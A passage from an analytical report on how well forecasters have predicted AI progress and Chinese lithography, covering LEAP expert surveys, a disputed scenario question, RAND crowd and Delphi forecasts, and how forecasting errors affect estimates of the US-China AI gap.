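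Forecasters remained too cautious even after the first of these solutions. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that superforecasters gave a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who noted that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

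The exact wording of the question matters here too. LEAP asked only about solving a problem. A forecast that someone would receive a prize would still be undecided, because the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, wrote its rules before AI could do such work and has not decided whether to pay for the Riemann proof (International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)).

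In spring 2026, LEAP asked experts how long a software task AI models would be able to complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

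The experts' forecast was in line with past progress. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months, the pace METR found in 2025 for the preceding six years. One model then raised the record most of the way to 3.4 hours in three weeks. If the record kept doubling every seven months from there, it would reach almost seven hours by the end of December, twice the median forecast. METR's better-known figures don't settle whether the forecast was right, because they are for tasks that models complete half the time, which are much longer.

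An earlier LEAP forecast proved wrong even sooner. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to solve 14 per cent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, according to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's post. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had together already solved three.

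These early results may make LEAP's forecasters look more pessimistic about AI progress than they are. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can be answered early only if it happens, so forecasts that expected too much won't be proven wrong until their deadlines pass. The size of the misses and the similar pattern in the older tournament still suggest that forecasters underestimate AI progress.

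### A question with three meanings

One of LEAP's most widely quoted results may not measure what experts believe. The institute's white paper originally reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance that AI progress by 2030 would most closely match a "rapid" scenario. The forum writer titotal, following up a complaint by another user, Yarrow Bouchard, showed that the survey had instead asked panellists to estimate what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030. A footnote described a third version, the probability that the panel would choose "rapid".

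Suppose a panellist thinks rapid progress has a 23 per cent chance. She expects 85 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20 per cent if it doesn't. LEAP scores answers by their squared error, so her best answer is the expected average, 0.23 × 85 + 0.77 × 20, or about 35 per cent. If LEAP used the absolute error instead, her best answer would be 20 per cent, even though her belief about AI would be the same.

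The calculation also works backwards. Someone with the same expectations about the panel who answered 23 per cent would give rapid progress only about a 5 per cent chance. But panellists who misread the question as simply asking how likely rapid progress was would have meant that its chance was 23 per cent. The published average probably mixes both kinds of answer, since at least one superforecaster admitted to misreading the question, which ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios.

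The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23 per cent of LEAP panellists to choose the rapid scenario. But it defended the question, arguing that people may disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger of the institute added that asking about other experts separates a stubborn forecaster's own opinion from what the group will say. titotal accepted that the institute needs questions it can score, but suggested also asking directly how likely each scenario is.

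Bouchard raised another problem that the correction doesn't solve. Even the "slow" scenario has household robots making coffee and loading dishwashers in some homes by 2030. Panellists who doubted that had no slower option, and seeing such a scenario called slow may have pushed up their other answers. Only one of the report's 18 questions is in dispute. Asking panellists whether China would be "close behind" in 2030 would create the same problem, but forecasts tied to a published score or a wafer count are less open to this kind of confusion.

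### Two ways to forecast Chinese lithography

RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* covers a subject much closer to the two forecasts. It compares a crowd of online forecasters with a Delphi group, in which experts give estimates, consider one another's reasons and then revise. Ying Yi Dang, a technology fellow at RAND who helped develop the questions, told the RAND Forecasting Initiative that the results would inform policy proposals for keeping the American lead in AI.

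In October and November 2024, the crowd gave a 37 per cent chance that a Chinese organisation would produce immersion DUV machines able to process at least 140 wafers an hour before 1 January 2026 (RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024)). ASML's best machine of this type is about twice as fast. Prototypes and research machines didn't count. In the same months, the crowd gave a 45 per cent chance for EUV machines able to process 90 wafers an hour before 1 January 2030 (RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024)).

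No Chinese company is known to have met the first deadline. ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026) says the Delphi group was slightly more accurate than the crowd and put more emphasis on how little time China had. Since the answer was no, the Delphi group's forecast was presumably somewhat below the crowd's 37 per cent. Both groups identified similar factors.

One settled question is far too little to show that Delphi groups forecast better. The crowd was also on the right side of 50 per cent, and its Brier score of 0.14 is better than a coin toss would get. A slightly later deadline might have changed the result. A state-owned company in Shanghai has since begun producing immersion DUV machines, and if the deadline were the end of 2026, the answer would depend on how many wafers the machines can process an hour. The crowd's members also had less reason than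 usual to be careful, because RAND had announced in advance that it would not score either question.

The crowd's 45 per cent for EUV looks harder to defend. The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* starts from how long ASML took. It compares China's 2025 EUV prototype with machines that ASML had between 2006 and 2008, 12 to 14 years before 5-nanometre chips made with EUV entered commercial production. Adding those years to 2025 gives 2037 to 2039 for commercial production in China. The same method gives 2033 to 2036 for Chinese immersion DUV machines that can make 7-nanometre chips in large volumes.

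These dates are based on one company's history, and China may well be faster, since it can follow ASML's path and use AI tools that ASML lacked. But China's suppliers are less experienced, and its chipmakers have been reluctant to use domestic machines. The dates also refer to large-scale commercial use, while RAND asked about machines capable of a certain speed, which could come years earlier. Even allowing for that difference, 45 per cent before 2030 seems high.

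Forecasters may have tended to underestimate progress in AI models and overestimate it in new physical industries, including hydrogen and lithography. A factory needs suppliers, trained staff and years of trial production, while a developer can release a better model in months. Three or four examples can't establish a rule, but they are a reason not to raise forecasts of Chinese chip production just because forecasts of AI progress have been too low.

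Forecasts of Taiwan's share have almost no track record. In 2023, TrendForce forecast that Taiwan's foundry share at 7, 5 and 3 nanometres would fall to 66 per cent by 2026. TSMC's expansion raises that share while SMIC's growth at 7 nanometres lowers it, so only a count by the same method can show whether the forecast was right.

### Why underestimating AI need not distort the gap

A forecaster can be badly wrong about how good AI will be and still be right about how far China will trail. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, and four months later, in November, DeepSeek published a model that did so on the same problems. Anyone who had thought this impossible before 2030 was wrong about both countries, but could still have predicted the gap between them correctly.

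The table uses an invented example to show how much the results can differ. The best American model starts seven points ahead on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and a forecaster expects both countries to gain 14 points a year for two years. In the other rows, both countries progress faster than forecast.

| | American gain a year | Chinese gain a year | Gap after two years | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
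| Forecast | 14 points | 14 points | 7 points | 6 |
| Both equally fast | 21 points | 21 points | 7 points | 4 |
| America faster | 21 points | 18 points | 13 points | 7.4 |
| China faster | 18 points | 21 points | 1 point | 0.7 |

The forecaster underestimates both countries by 8 to 14 points in all three cases. The forecast lag of six months is too short in one case, two months too long in another, and more than five months too long in the third. Knowing that people underestimate AI is therefore not enough to tell which way to correct their forecast of the gap.

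If the two errors mostly move together, the gap should be easier to forecast than either country's level. For errors with typical sizes σ₁ and σ₂ and a correlation of ρ, the typical error in the gap is

√(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

If forecasts of each country's score are typically off by 10 points and the two errors have a correlation of 0.9, forecasts of the gap are typically off by only 4.5 points. That is small compared with overall AI progress, but with scores rising 14 points a year it equals almost four months, more than half the average lag since 2023.

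The error in forecasts of the gap also depends on why forecasters underestimated progress. Better training methods spread to China within months, so forecasters who failed to foresee them would have been wrong about both countries by similar amounts. If they failed to foresee how many chips American companies would buy, or how much AI would speed up those companies' own research, they underestimated the United States more and probably expected too small a gap. If distillation worked better than they expected, they probably expected too large a gap.

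Forecasts that AI will reach a fixed threshold are more exposed to forecasters' general tendency to underestimate AI progress. Sentinel's forecast of a 73 per cent chance that a Chinese model will reach an ECI of 160 by March 2027 depends on the pace of AI progress as well as on China's position, so it is too low if forecasters still underestimate that pace. Lin's forecast of a 20 per cent chance that a Chinese company will overtake the American leaders needs no such adjustment, because it compares companies with each other.

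The few forecasts of the gap itself have a mixed record. The AI Futures Project's forecast of a three-to-six-month gap was close. Dborin predicted a date by which open-weight models would reach the frontier, but they were still behind when that date passed.

### What outside forecasters can't see

Taking the median of many forecasts cancels out individual mistakes, but not mistakes that everyone shares. Of the 277 experts in LEAP's survey of August and September 2025, 97 worked at policy think tanks and 57 in industry, and probably very few of those 57 worked for Chinese companies. If the experts who don't work for Chinese companies all rely on the same American benchmarks and news reports, surveying more of them won't correct for gaps in those sources.

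Secrecy makes the problem worse in lithography. The AI Futures Project called Yuliangsheng, the company behind one Chinese DUV machine, highly opaque and asked readers to help confirm even the year it was founded. In December 2023 a shareholder of SMEE, another Chinese toolmaker, announced a machine for 28-nanometre chips in a post that soon disappeared. Forecasters could have taken the disappearance as a sign of hidden progress or of an exaggerated claim. Such missing information makes forecasts less certain without showing whether they overestimate or underestimate China's progress.

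Forecasters can write questions that avoid secret information, but the answers reveal less. In 2022 RAND asked 60 forecasters on its platform whether SMEE would list a new lithography machine on its website (RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment Co. list a new lithography machine* (2022)). Anyone could check the website, but a company can list a machine that chipmakers don't want, or deliver one without listing it.

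A forecaster's stake in a policy is harder to correct for than it seems, because opposite forecasts can support the same policy. A supporter of export controls can stress that China is far behind, which suggests that the controls work, or that it is catching up, which suggests that they need tightening. The AI Futures Project, which supports the controls, expects Chinese lithography to develop slowly. ASML's chief executive said in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind, a reassuring estimate for ASML's investors. These interests don't make either estimate wrong, and the AI Futures Project at least publishes its starting dates and calculations, so readers who distrust its motives can substitute their own.
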